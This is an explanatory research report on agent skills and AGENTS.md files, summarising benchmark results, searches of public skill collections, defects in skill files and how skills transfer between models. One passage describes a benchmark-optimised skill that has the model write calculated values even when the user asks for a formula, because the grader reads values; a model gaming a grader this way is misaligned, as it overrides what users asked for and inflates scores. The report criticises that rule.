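In the library, 25 skills, some of which may also be among the 100, contain product-specific settings in the `metadata` field. The specification allows only simple pairs of text there, but its own checking tool accepts more complex entries. Kassis and colleagues warn that a product may use these settings, ignore them or reject them. A product that uses them can hide a skill from the model if the computer fails one of the listed requirements.

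Similar names can even have opposite effects. In the specification, `allowed-tools: Read` lets the agent read files without asking. Docker's `allowed_tools` field, which applies to skills that run in a separate agent, restricts that agent to the listed tools. An author who confuses the two could give an agent more freedom than intended.

### Why growth figures cannot settle the question

In ten months, the number of platforms that support skills rose from the seven on the standard's first list to more than 70. Models improved over the same period, and many more people began to use agents. Better models recognise more often that a skill applies and can follow longer procedures. Skills would therefore have become more valuable even if every company had kept its own format, so the platform count doesn't measure how much of the growth came from sharing one.

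Even a careful count of support for each format can mislead, because the result depends on which products are included. Barbaste and colleagues report that skills and the Model Context Protocol were tied in April 2026, each supported by six of eight harnesses. By July, nine of eleven harnesses supported skills and eight supported the protocol. But the researchers had added three harnesses in between, all of which support skills and two of which support the protocol. Among the original eight, the two formats were still tied.

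An experiment could isolate the effect of automatic discovery by giving the same model the same instructions twice, once as a skill that the harness lists for the model and once as an ordinary text file in the project. Researchers would then compare how often the agent used the instructions and completed the task. Most tests of skills instead compare an agent that has the instructions with one that doesn't, which measures the value of the text but not what the format adds.

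To learn whether the standard speeds adoption, researchers would need to compare products that added support for it at different times. They could measure how many skills each active user ran before and after a product added support, and compare the difference with the trend in products that had not yet done so. The companies hold most of that data. They also choose when to add support, and may do so because demand is already rising, so researchers would have to check that the two groups were growing at similar rates beforehand.

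Claude Code added support for AGENTS.md late, in September 2026, and by default nothing changed for projects that had a CLAUDE.md. Outsiders could compare those projects with ones that had only AGENTS.md, because public repositories often record which agent helped write a change. If Claude Code's share of the work rose faster after September in the projects with only AGENTS.md, the shared file probably helped. The two groups would need to have had similar trends before September, and teams that had already written a CLAUDE.md may have liked Claude Code more.

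## How much ability does a skill add, and to which models?

In SkillsBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, expert-written skills raised the average pass rate across 18 pairings of model and harness from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Individual pairings gained between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Conditions were favourable because every task came with good skills that fitted it. Agents that have to search a public collection for a skill gain much less, and some get no measurable benefit.

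### How SkillsBench works

The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight domains, from analysing river records for flood risk to repairing broken software. Contributors estimate that most would take a specialist one to four hours. A script checks each result against fixed criteria, so the score doesn't depend on a person's or a model's judgement.

Each agent attempts every task three times without skills and three times with a folder of skills for that task. The instructions are the same in both cases and never mention the skills, so the agent has to find and open them on its own. The latest version uses 18 × 87 × 2 × 3 = 9,396 runs.

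Li and colleagues banned skills that include a task's file names, constants or expected outputs, because a skill that contained the answer would make the comparison worthless. They accepted only 87 of the 400 submitted tasks. They also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter for quality. Both choices raise the average gain, so 16.6 points is an estimate for tasks that suit a skill, not for an agent's work in general.

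Earlier versions gave different figures. Zhang and colleagues cite one in which the average gain was 16.2 points and skills that agents wrote for themselves made no measurable difference. In the latest version, those self-written skills made results worse.

### Where skills help and where they hurt

On the flood task, agents without a skill improvised a statistical method and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill specified the method that the US Geological Survey uses, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and included the function calls for applying it. Agents with the skill passed 68.5% of the time.

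| Domain | Gain (pp) | With skills | Without skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
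| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialised procedures that rarely appear in training data. The table fits that explanation better than the simpler one that skills help wherever agents are weak. Agents were already fairly good at natural science and gained the most there, while in finance they started lowest and gained less than average.

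Results in the smaller domains depend heavily on single tasks. In cybersecurity, where a gain matters for misuse as well as for defence, the pass rate rose by 81.5 points on detecting an intrusion and by 59.3 on auditing software dependencies. Those two tasks account for the domain's entire gain, as the average pass rate on the other five fell slightly.

Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest fall was 7.4 percentage points, which occurred on two tasks, one about scheduling exams and one about detecting data theft on a network. Each task's average covers 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so a fall of 7.4 points amounts to four runs and could be chance. But the transcripts suggest some real causes. Some skills prescribed a heavier procedure than the task needed or replaced a better approach that the agent would have taken by itself. Others sent the agent to a tool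 that it couldn't debug.

An average over 18 pairings can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models in each of three harnesses. On 32 of the tasks, the same skills helped some model-harness pairings and hurt others. Chance would produce some of these reversals, because an agent's results vary from run to run. But the transcripts show some agents struggling to carry out or adapt a procedure that other agents could use.

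Tasks with more skill material tended to gain less. Tasks with up to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, and tasks with four or more gained 10.1. The five tasks with the longest skill texts gained only 0.7 points. These comparisons are between different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the pattern.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

If agents could write good skills unaided, nobody would need to share them. Li and colleagues tested whether they can, using three pairings. One session of the agent wrote skills for a type of task, and a fresh session then attempted the task with those skills.

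| Pairing | No skills | Agent's own skills | Expert-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Skills the agents wrote themselves lowered their scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Part of the drop came from bad content. On a task about measuring vital signs by radar, the agent's skill left out a cross-check that the expert's included, and its limits were too loose to catch an implausible result. In Claude Code, the agent also wrote the skill and did the task in a single run, and on one task writing the skill used up the run before the agent produced an answer.

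Neither problem fully explains the losses in Codex and Gemini CLI. Those agents wrote their skills in advance, but in 10 of the 12 transcripts that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened them, so the skills could not have misled it. Missing runs, which appear to count as failures, could account for about one point of the loss in Codex and three in Gemini CLI. The experiment is good evidence that these agents could not replace the experts, but the set-up may explain much of the size of the loss.

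### Do trailing models catch up?

A model that already passes 90% of tasks can't gain 25 points. Normalised gain allows for this by dividing the gain by the room left for improvement:

normalised gain = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) ÷ (100 − pass rate without)

In OpenHands, skills raised GPT-5.5's score from 51.5% to 67.3%. It gained 15.8 of a possible 48.5 points, a normalised gain of 32.6%, which means skills removed about a third of its failures.

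Li and colleagues ran 15 models in OpenHands, so the harness can't explain the differences between them. The table shows seven.

| Model in OpenHands | Without skills | With skills | Gain (pp) | Normalised gain | GPT-5.5's lead without skills (pp) | GPT-5.5's lead with skills (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% | – | – |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% | 18.8 | 8.9 |
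| Kimi K2.6 | 33.4% | 54.0% | 20.6 | 31.0% | 18.1 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 50.1% | 23.2 | 31.8% | 24.6 | 17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 | 15.5% | 5.8 | 13.2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | 20.5% | 33.4 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% | 35.5 | 47.2 |

GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, closed more than half of its gap with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's lead over the other five models from Chinese companies also shrank, and its average lead over all six fell from 23.5 points to 18.1. The margin of error on each pass rate is about six points either way, so the change for any one model could be partly luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for all six gaps shrinking.

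How much a model catches up when given skills depends on the measure. Skills narrowed the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 by 7.4 points, but DeepSeek's normalised gain was slightly lower than GPT-5.5's. It failed 1.51 times as often as GPT-5.5 without skills and 1.53 times as often with them. GLM 5.1 narrowed the gap on both measures, failing 1.39 times as often as GPT-5.5 without skills and 1.27 times as often with them.

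Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model without skills, fell a further 11.7 points behind. Its main difficulty was probably carrying out the instructions, since it passed only 29.8% of the runs in which it opened a skill, compared with 68.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same harness. Flash Lite also opened a skill in only 46.4% of its runs, the lowest rate of all, but Pro opened one in just 54.0% and still gained 19.0 points.

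Without skills, Claude Opus 4.8 had the second-highest score in OpenHands, behind GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's lead more than doubled when both models had skills, so a high starting score doesn't fully explain why Opus 4.8 gained less. The harness may be part of the reason. The slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11.1 points from skills in OpenHands and 18.2 in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

GLM 5.1 with skills passed 58.4% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 without them passed 51.5%. A firm with a good collection of skills could therefore use the weaker model and still outperform a competitor that uses the stronger one without skills. If the competitor installs the same skills, GPT-5.5 leads again by 8.9 points. The skills also don't help GLM 5.1 with a job that nobody has written a procedure for.

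The contributors drew their skills from public repositories and their own experience, so these results don't establish how well a skill developed with one model works on another. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is more likely to last. Capable models that trail the leader tend to gain a lot from good skills, while very weak ones gain little.

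### Searching a large collection

In ordinary use, nobody puts the right skill in the folder beforehand. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) removed the benchmark's advantages one at a time in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*. They collected 34,198 public skills from skills.sh and another catalogue and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks with three models, each in a different harness.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
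|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| The benchmark's skills, to load if it chose | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| A search of the public collection plus the benchmark's skills | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| A search of the public collection alone | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

When Claude could search only public skills, it gained 3 points, compared with 20 under the best conditions. Kimi and Qwen scored slightly lower than they did without skills. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills misled the two models, but differences of two points or less could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that the search didn't help them.

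Under these conditions, the trailing models also stopped catching up. Claude led Kimi by 13.6 points without skills, by 12.3 with the benchmark's skills, and by 18.6 when both had to rely on the public collection. Liu and colleagues think stronger models are better at ignoring unhelpful material. Claude loaded a public skill in 16% of runs, compared with 38% for Kimi and 55% for Qwen.

Agents had trouble both finding skills and choosing among them. The best search method placed 65.5% of the right skills among its first five results, compared with 26.6% for a plain keyword search. Even with the right skills in the folder, Claude loaded all of them in only 49% of runs, and this fell to 31% when the researchers added distracting ones. Li and colleagues had concluded that discovery is usually not the bottleneck, but they counted discovery as successful if the agent opened any one of the task's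 skills, even if it missed the one it needed most.

A few similar skills are harder to tell apart than many unrelated ones. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), the top choice among 100 candidates was correct 84.1% of the time when the alternatives were random, compared with 70.5% among five similar candidates and 53.4% among 100 similar ones. Yin and colleagues' suggested limit of about 100 installed skills may therefore be too high for a collection full of near-duplicates and too low for a varied one.

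The most relevant skill is also not always the most useful. Cheng and colleagues took 23 single-skill tasks and found the five most relevant candidates for each in a collection of 37,596 marketplace skills. In 16 of 69 comparisons, a lower-ranked candidate produced better results than the top one. Ranking the candidates by whether they supported the task's operations raised the top candidate's pass rate by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points, or little more than one extra task in 23.

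Part of the drop from benchmark to public collection occurs because the benchmark's skills closely fit its tasks. Liu and colleagues describe a task that involves counting flood days. Its three skills supply the data service to call, the address of the flood thresholds and code for the counting, which together nearly spell out the solution. Even if such a skill doesn't state the answer, it can be much closer to the task than most skills in a public registry.

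The agent can recover some of the loss by adapting the skills it finds. Liu and colleagues let it attempt the task once, without seeing the score, and then rewrite the skills to fit the task. Claude's pass rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the benchmark's skills. It didn't improve when the collection lacked them, so rewriting could not make up for missing knowledge. This method also requires an extra attempt at every task.

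Public skills did better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks not designed around skills. Claude passed 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with skills from the public collection and 65.5% after rewriting them. *SkillRet* (2026) reports that in a separate test on Terminal-Bench, skills found by search left the success rate unchanged and cut the cost by 10%. An ordinary user can probably expect a much smaller gain than SkillsBench's average.

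### Defects in public skills

Public skills vary more in quality than the benchmark's skills. Li and colleagues scored skills out of 12 for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 and public ones averaged 6.2.

Zhang and colleagues ran 31 automatic checks on the 138,133 SKILL.md files they had collected. They detected at least one defect in 91.8% of the files and an average of 2.5 defects per file. With looser or stricter thresholds, the share of files with at least one defect stayed between 88.8% and 94.6%.

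Many of these defects are minor. In 44.3% of the files, a heading repeats the skill's name, which wastes a few tokens, and 32.1% have too many examples in the main file. The most common defect, missing guidance on when to use the skill, matters more because it makes the skill harder to find. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that 92% of skills are broken.

The checks also found defects in all but 419 of 2,406 skills from popular repositories, defined as those with at least 10,000 GitHub stars. The checks are therefore better at spotting departures from the recommended format than at identifying useless skills.

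Serious problems are rarer. About 5.8% of the files contain items such as passwords, personal file paths or options that skip safety checks, and 4.7% contain destructive commands without a confirmation step or commands that hide errors. Both figures may be too high, because the checks match text patterns that can also occur in legitimate security work. On the registry ClawHub, 63 of the 108 appeals that authors filed against security warnings concerned genuine security-auditing skills that mention credentials.

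A skill file can pass a format check and still describe a poor method. Zhang and colleagues didn't run agents on tasks with the skills, so their defect count can't show how many of the skills would raise a pass rate. The search experiments are better evidence of what public skills add.

### Tests of AGENTS.md

AGENTS.md has improved success rates less than skills have. A skill can supply a method that the model doesn't know, whereas AGENTS.md mostly describes a project that the agent can inspect for itself. The clearest benefit of AGENTS.md is that it makes some agents more efficient.

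Griffiths, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, gave GitHub Copilot's command-line agent two tasks in one repository, with and without a twelve-line AGENTS.md. In a single run of the harder task, the agent was 44% slower and cost 41% more with the file. Over five runs per condition, however, the median results were better with the file, which cut the time by 27% on the easier task and brought a 9 to 10% improvement on the harder one. In two of the five runs without the file, the agent wasted time finding its way around or building software that nobody had requested. The foundation has since described the results as useful evidence and not a general benchmark, which seems right for a test of one agent in one project.

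In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar savings in a larger test. They had Codex recreate 124 small code changes from ten projects. With an AGENTS.md file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median output fell by about 17%. They inspected a sample to check that the agent had made a real attempt, but didn't test whether its code was correct.

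Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, did test correctness. They ran four agents on 138 new tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, and on 300 tasks from an older benchmark, for which the agents generated the files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Agent-generated files lowered it by 0.5% on the older benchmark and 2% on the new tasks, which could also be due to chance, and increased the cost by 20% and 23% respectively. The developers' files increased the cost by up to 19%.

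The agents did follow the files. They used a package manager called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which cost more but didn't help them solve significantly more tasks.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached much the same result as the larger study, with 288 runs in three projects. Claude Code passed 55.6% of its runs with AGENTS.md and 53.3% without, while Codex passed 56.9% with it and 58.8% without. In the near misses that Khatri examined, the agents had made engineering mistakes that no fact about the project would have prevented. The experiment is weak evidence on its own because, with at most 17 tasks per agent, it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

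The studies disagree more about cost. Khatri notes that the studies used different agents, but Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex too, and its average cost also rose. The studies also measured different things, which explains some of the conflict. Lulla and colleagues found that time and output fell, but the median total token count, most of it input, rose by about 1%.

The file's content probably matters too. In one of Khatri's projects, AGENTS.md included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished 23% sooner. Instructions to run extra tests would have the opposite effect. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only requirements that the project's README doesn't already cover, such as unusual conventions, and to measure the file's effect before adopting it.

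## Does a skill made with one model work on another?

A skill made with one model usually works on another, at least on the kind of task the skill covers. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian et al., 2026) tested 56 combinations of source model, receiving model and benchmark. In 49 of them, the receiving model scored higher with another model's skill than with no skill. In the worst case, though, a score on spreadsheet tasks fell from 50.5% to 18.1%. Researchers call it negative transfer when a transferred skill makes a model do worse than it does with no skill.

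Most of the evidence comes from experiments that share a design. A source model attempts practice tasks and develops a skill from its successes and failures. The researchers then freeze the skill and give it to a target model, which attempts the test tasks with and without it. Some researchers also have the target develop its own skill the same way, to see whether a borrowed skill helps less.

It matters that the source model practices with a skill while writing it. In SkillsBench, agents that wrote their own skills in one session did worse with them than without them. In the transfer experiments, the source model tries out each draft and revises it, and most of the methods reject changes that lower the score.

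### Strong models' skills on weaker models

The largest gains appear in *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which used 85 SkillsBench tasks. For each task, one session of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a skill and did the task with it. A second session, which couldn't see the skill, wrote tests for the result and explained any failures. Once the result passed those tests, the researchers ran the benchmark's own tests, up to five times per task, and told Opus only whether the result had passed. They then gave the finished skills to six other models from five companies.

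| Model | No skill | With Opus 4.6's skills | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (source) | 30.6% | 71.1% | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.6% | 65.0% | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0% | 63.1% | 43.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.4% | 54.5% | 44.1 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 8.4% | 50.8% | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.0% | 48.8% | 35.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4.9% | 43.1% | 38.2 |

All six models, including three open-weight ones (Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 3), did better with the skills than Opus did without them. Most of the skills also worked in a different harness. Opus developed them in Claude Code, while GPT-5.2 used them in Codex and four of the other models used them in the Terminus-2 harness.

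GPT-5.2 also passed 69.8% of the tasks using skills it had developed itself, a gain of 40.2 points. With Opus's skills, it achieved 88% of that gain without any practice.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues tested the skills on the same tasks that Opus had practised on, and the checks had already shown Opus which versions worked. The results are therefore good evidence that a weak model can repeat a job that a strong one has worked out, but much weaker evidence about new jobs of the same type. Repeating a job may be enough for a firm that prepares the same report every month.

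In *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026), Opus 4.6 built skills from the task instructions and public sources such as documentation. It wrote its own tests, and the benchmark's tests stayed hidden until the end. Its pass rate rose from 25.5% to 43.6%, less than half the gain in *CoEvoSkills*. The methods differ in other ways too, but access to the benchmark's pass-or-fail results in *CoEvoSkills* may explain much of the difference. The *OPENSKILL* skills still transferred to four weaker models: Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 3.

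### A small model's skills on larger ones

Tang and colleagues used separate tasks for practice and testing. In their method, a model keeps notes on recurring errors and successful strategies, and uses them to propose one change to its skills at a time. The method keeps a change only if it raises the score on a separate set of validation tasks. The researchers put the full skill into the target model's context, so no target could fail by overlooking it.

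The smallest model used to create skills was Qwen-3.5-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The table shows how four larger models performed with its skills on two benchmarks, one of research-level maths and one of spreadsheet editing.

| Target model | Maths: no skill | Maths: 4B model's skill | Maths: own skill | Spreadsheets: no skill | Spreadsheets: 4B model's skill | Spreadsheets: own skill |
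|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 28.2% | 61.0% | 56.3% | 24.3% | 25.0% | 33.6% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 33.9% | 62.6% | 61.9% | 40.8% | 40.6% | 81.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 33.9% | 73.1% | 56.7% | 48.3% | 37.1% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.0% | 67.5% | 72.6% | 50.5% | 18.1% | 76.6% |

The small model's skill roughly doubled every score on maths, and three of the four models did better with it than with their own skills. On spreadsheets, it made almost no difference to two models and lowered the scores of the two that had done best without a skill.

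The maths result is less surprising because the benchmark, LiveMathematicianBench, is multiple choice. *SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also developed a skill for it, using GPT-5.5, and published one of the skill's rules, which is that when several options are true, the model should prefer the strongest one it can justify. GPT-5.5's score rose from 37.6% to 66.9% after a single accepted edit to the skill.

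A rule like that is exam technique, which a small model can discover and a larger one can apply to maths it already knows. If the 4B model's skill contained something similar, that would explain why it worked so well on Gemini, but it would also make the skill less useful outside the test. When Yang and colleagues moved a skill from one maths benchmark to another, three models gained only 1.3 to 3.7 points.

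Across the five benchmarks in *WikiSkill*, models scored higher with another model's skill than with their own in 23 of 54 comparisons. One reason is that working out a procedure and carrying it out are separate abilities. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about long US Treasury documents, the 4B model's skill lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised Qwen-3.6-27B's from 42.1% to 52.9%. Tang and colleagues found that small models lost track of the search steps in long documents and went back to their usual way of reading, while stronger models kept following the steps.

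In *Branch2Skill*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model attempt the practice tasks and another write a skill from those attempts. In 25 pairings, GPT-5.5 wrote the best maths skill for every model, by 2.8 to 9.3 points. The choice of writer mattered less on a question-answering benchmark, so a strong writer may be worth paying for mainly when the material is hard.

A strong model can also benefit from a skill based on a weaker model's attempts. GPT-5.5 scored 41.8% on spreadsheet tasks without a skill, 73.6% with a skill it had written from GPT-5.4's attempts, and 77.5% with one it had written from its own.

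### When a skill makes the target worse

The skills in these experiments went through many rounds of testing, but ordinary public skills are riskier for weak models. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) took public skills that already helped a strong model, including Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill, and gave them unchanged to smaller models. In six of eight tests, the smaller model did worse with the skill than without it. The last column shows the results after the researchers adapted each skill to the model.

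| Task | Weak model | No skill | Original skill | Adapted skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | GPT-4.1 mini | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4 mini | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% |
| Spreadsheets | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% |
| Treasury documents | GPT-4.1 mini | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| Treasury documents | GPT-5.4 mini | 21.4% | 14.3% | 30.0% |
| Data analysis | GPT-4.1 mini | 74.7% | 68.7% | 80.7% |
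| Data analysis | GPT-5.4 mini | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% |
| Data analysis | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% |

The strong models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-122B, gained 1.3 to 8.5 points from the same skills. Some of the weak models' losses could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 mini's drop on the Treasury documents, for example, was six questions out of 70. Other losses are less likely to be due to chance, such as Qwen3.5-2B's drop from 29 correct answers to 11 in data analysis.

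*SkVM* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a wider test of eight models in three harnesses. Skills lowered the score on 15% of tasks. The share was 7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25% for Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model. In a minimal harness, Qwen3-30B did worse with the original skill than with no skill in 11 of 14 task categories.

Sometimes a skill fails on another model because the skill itself is bad. Yan and colleagues compared their own skills with ones that Opus 4.6 had made using two other methods, Memento and AutoSkill. Memento's skills transferred reasonably well to the four weaker models, but AutoSkill's made them score lower than they did with no skill. AutoSkill's skills didn't help Opus either, which scored 24.7% with them and 25.5% without. The researchers suggest that these skills were too closely tied to Opus, but it seems more likely that they were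 poor and that Opus was better at working around them.

### Model, harness and environment

A skill's author makes assumptions about the model, the harness and the computer the skill will run on. Chen and colleagues traced failures to all three, and each can change independently of the others.

A public skill for making PowerPoint slides recommends PptxGenJS, a library called from code. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 100 with this skill. In the harness OpenCode, the small model Devstral Small mistook the library for a command and kept trying to run it. Without a skill, it chose a different library, python-pptx, and scored 95.

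**Harness.** With the same skill, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 on a scheduling task in the researchers' minimal harness and 0 in OpenCode. OpenCode adds long tool documentation to the context, and with that extra text the model made a formatting error that left its output unreadable. Across the tasks the researchers compared, the harness affected scores about as much as the model did.

In two tasks, the researchers also changed the environment by removing a required software library. Two Qwen models then succeeded in only 33% to 67% of runs. Opus 4.6 still succeeded every time, but it produced 56% to 69% more text because it had to diagnose the problem and install the library.

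A skill developed in one harness sometimes works as well in another, but not always, even when the model stays the same. Yang and colleagues developed a spreadsheet skill with GPT-5.5 in Codex and moved it to Claude Code, still using GPT-5.5. The score there rose from 22.1% to 81.8%, slightly above the 80.4% from a skill developed in Claude Code itself. But a maths skill moved the same way added only 1.6 points, compared with 15.7 for one developed in Claude Code.

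### General procedures and workarounds

Gemini 3.5 Flash's spreadsheet score fell because the skill was suited to the 4B model. That model often failed when it tried to run code, so its skill included workarounds, such as one-line Python commands and rules for converting text, and split the checking into many small steps. This helped the small model, whose own score rose from 14.6% to 21.1%. But the instructions kept Gemini from writing one complete script, which it could have done, and the extra checks could use up its allowance of steps before it finished. With a spreadsheet skill from Qwen-3.6-27B, Gemini scored 63.4%.

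An instruction is a general procedure if it exists because of the task, and a workaround if it exists because of one model's weakness. In the expense-report skill, an instruction to convert foreign receipts at the rate on the day of purchase would apply to any model, and to a human clerk. An instruction to process receipts five at a time would help only a model that loses track of longer lists, and would slow down a better one.

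Some instructions in a skill are tailored to the test rather than to the model. The spreadsheet skill in *SKILLOPT* has the model write calculated values into cells even when the user asks for a formula, because the benchmark's grader reads the values. That rule can raise any model's benchmark score, but it would probably annoy an office worker who asked for a formula. A skill can therefore transfer well between models and still be less useful in practice than its scores suggest.

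### Adapting a skill to a new model

Skills can also fail because of what they leave out. Lan and colleagues argue that a strong model supplies steps the skill's author never wrote down, and a weak one skips them. In one spreadsheet task, GPT-4.1 mini recalculated the workbook and treated the lack of an error message as its check. It never reopened the file to look at the cells it had changed.

Their method finds these gaps by comparing a strong and a weak model on the same tasks. Another model divides each attempt into steps and gives every step two labels, one for its role (such as preparation, main action or check) and one for the specific technique. The method then lines up the two sequences and adds up the differences:

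| Comparison | Cost |
|---|---|
| Same role and same technique | 0 |
| Same role, different technique | 0.5 |
| Different role, same technique | 0.75 |
| Different role and different technique | 1 |
| A step with no counterpart | 1 |

distance = lowest possible total cost ÷ (strong model's steps + weak model's steps)

If each model takes five steps and the best alignment has a penalty of 4, the distance is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. A distance of zero means both models took the same steps in the same order.

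A model then edits the skill to spell out the missing steps, and the weak model tries again. After up to six rounds, the researchers keep the version that does best on 30 validation tasks.

The adapted skills beat both the original skill and no skill in all eight tests. The best result was on spreadsheets, where GPT-4.1 mini rose from 25.5% to 48.5%, closing more than half of its gap with GPT-5.4. In the other seven tests, the adapted skill was only 1.5 to 8.7 points better than no skill, which means that much of its gain over the original skill came from undoing the harm the original caused.

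Taking the same steps as a strong model doesn't guarantee the same results. With the original spreadsheet skill, the distance between GPT-5.4 mini's steps and GPT-5.4's fell by about half, from 0.227 to 0.111, but mini's pass rate also fell, from 48.0% to 39.5%. Lan and colleagues say their method can supply missing steps but is unlikely to help a model that lacks the underlying ability.

The adapted spreadsheet skills also helped GPT-5.4, although the researchers had written them for weaker models. Its score rose from 67.5% with the original skill to 76.5% with the version for GPT-4.1 mini and 81.3% with the one for GPT-5.4 mini. Gemini, by contrast, did worse with the 4B model's skill. The results probably differ because many of the steps added to the spreadsheet skills came from GPT-5.4's own successful attempts, which it had not managed consistently, whereas the 4B model's instructions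 were based on that model's limitations.

Chen and colleagues instead produce a separate version of a skill for each combination of model and harness. Their system, SkVM, first tests each combination on 26 basic abilities, such as writing shell commands or following a sequence of steps. It then rewrites any instruction that requires more than the model can do. For example, one model couldn't work out shortened file paths, so the system replaced them with full ones. SkVM also writes a script that checks for missing software and installs it.

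With these versions, scores fell on 4.5% of tasks, compared with 15% for the original skills. The largest gap between two harnesses shrank from 13 points to 5. But one portable file becomes many specialised ones. Eight models and three harnesses require 24 versions, which the system would have to produce again whenever the author changed the original.

### How this compares with distillation

In January 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used a tool called upskill to try to pass an ability from a closed model to open ones. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a skill for programming GPUs, the graphics processors that run AI models, and Hugging Face gave it to smaller open models. The results were mixed, which fits the experiments above, in which the same skill could help one weak model and hurt another.

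The established way to move an ability from a strong model to a weaker one is distillation. A developer trains the weaker model, called the student, on the outputs of the strong model, called the teacher.

| | Distillation | Transferring a skill |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The student's weights | The text in the model's context |
| Main cost | Collecting outputs and training each student | Developing the skill once, then processing it at every use |
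| What it carries | Patterns in the teacher's outputs, including ones nobody has described | Steps that someone has written down, plus scripts and reference files |
| What it requires | Access to the student's weights | A model that can find the skill and follow it |

A model uses tokens every time it reads a skill. The skills in *SKILLOPT* took between 20.8 million and 213.8 million tokens to develop, though the finished texts were only 379 to 1,995 tokens long. The longest, the spreadsheet skill, took 21.4 million. A model that read it once per task would use that many tokens on reading after about 10,700 tasks. An agent would reach that total sooner because it processes its context again at every step. A distilled model doesn't need to read any instructions, which could make training worthwhile for a task that a company performs millions of times.

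Distillation can also transfer things that a skill leaves out. A teacher model's outputs may reflect patterns that nobody has managed to put into words, such as which details matter or when an answer looks wrong, and a student model can learn some of these from enough examples. The advantage of a skill is that a person can read and correct it in a few minutes, which is impossible with a model's weights. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by training a model on what it has gained from a skill, so that it no longer needs the text.

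Researchers disagree about whether skill transfer is a kind of distillation. Lan and colleagues call their method training-free distillation because the skill captures the strong model's way of working. Yang and colleagues reject the label for their own method. In most of their experiments, GPT-5.5 reviewed the target model's attempts and edited the skill. To see how much this stronger model contributed, they also had the target model do the editing.

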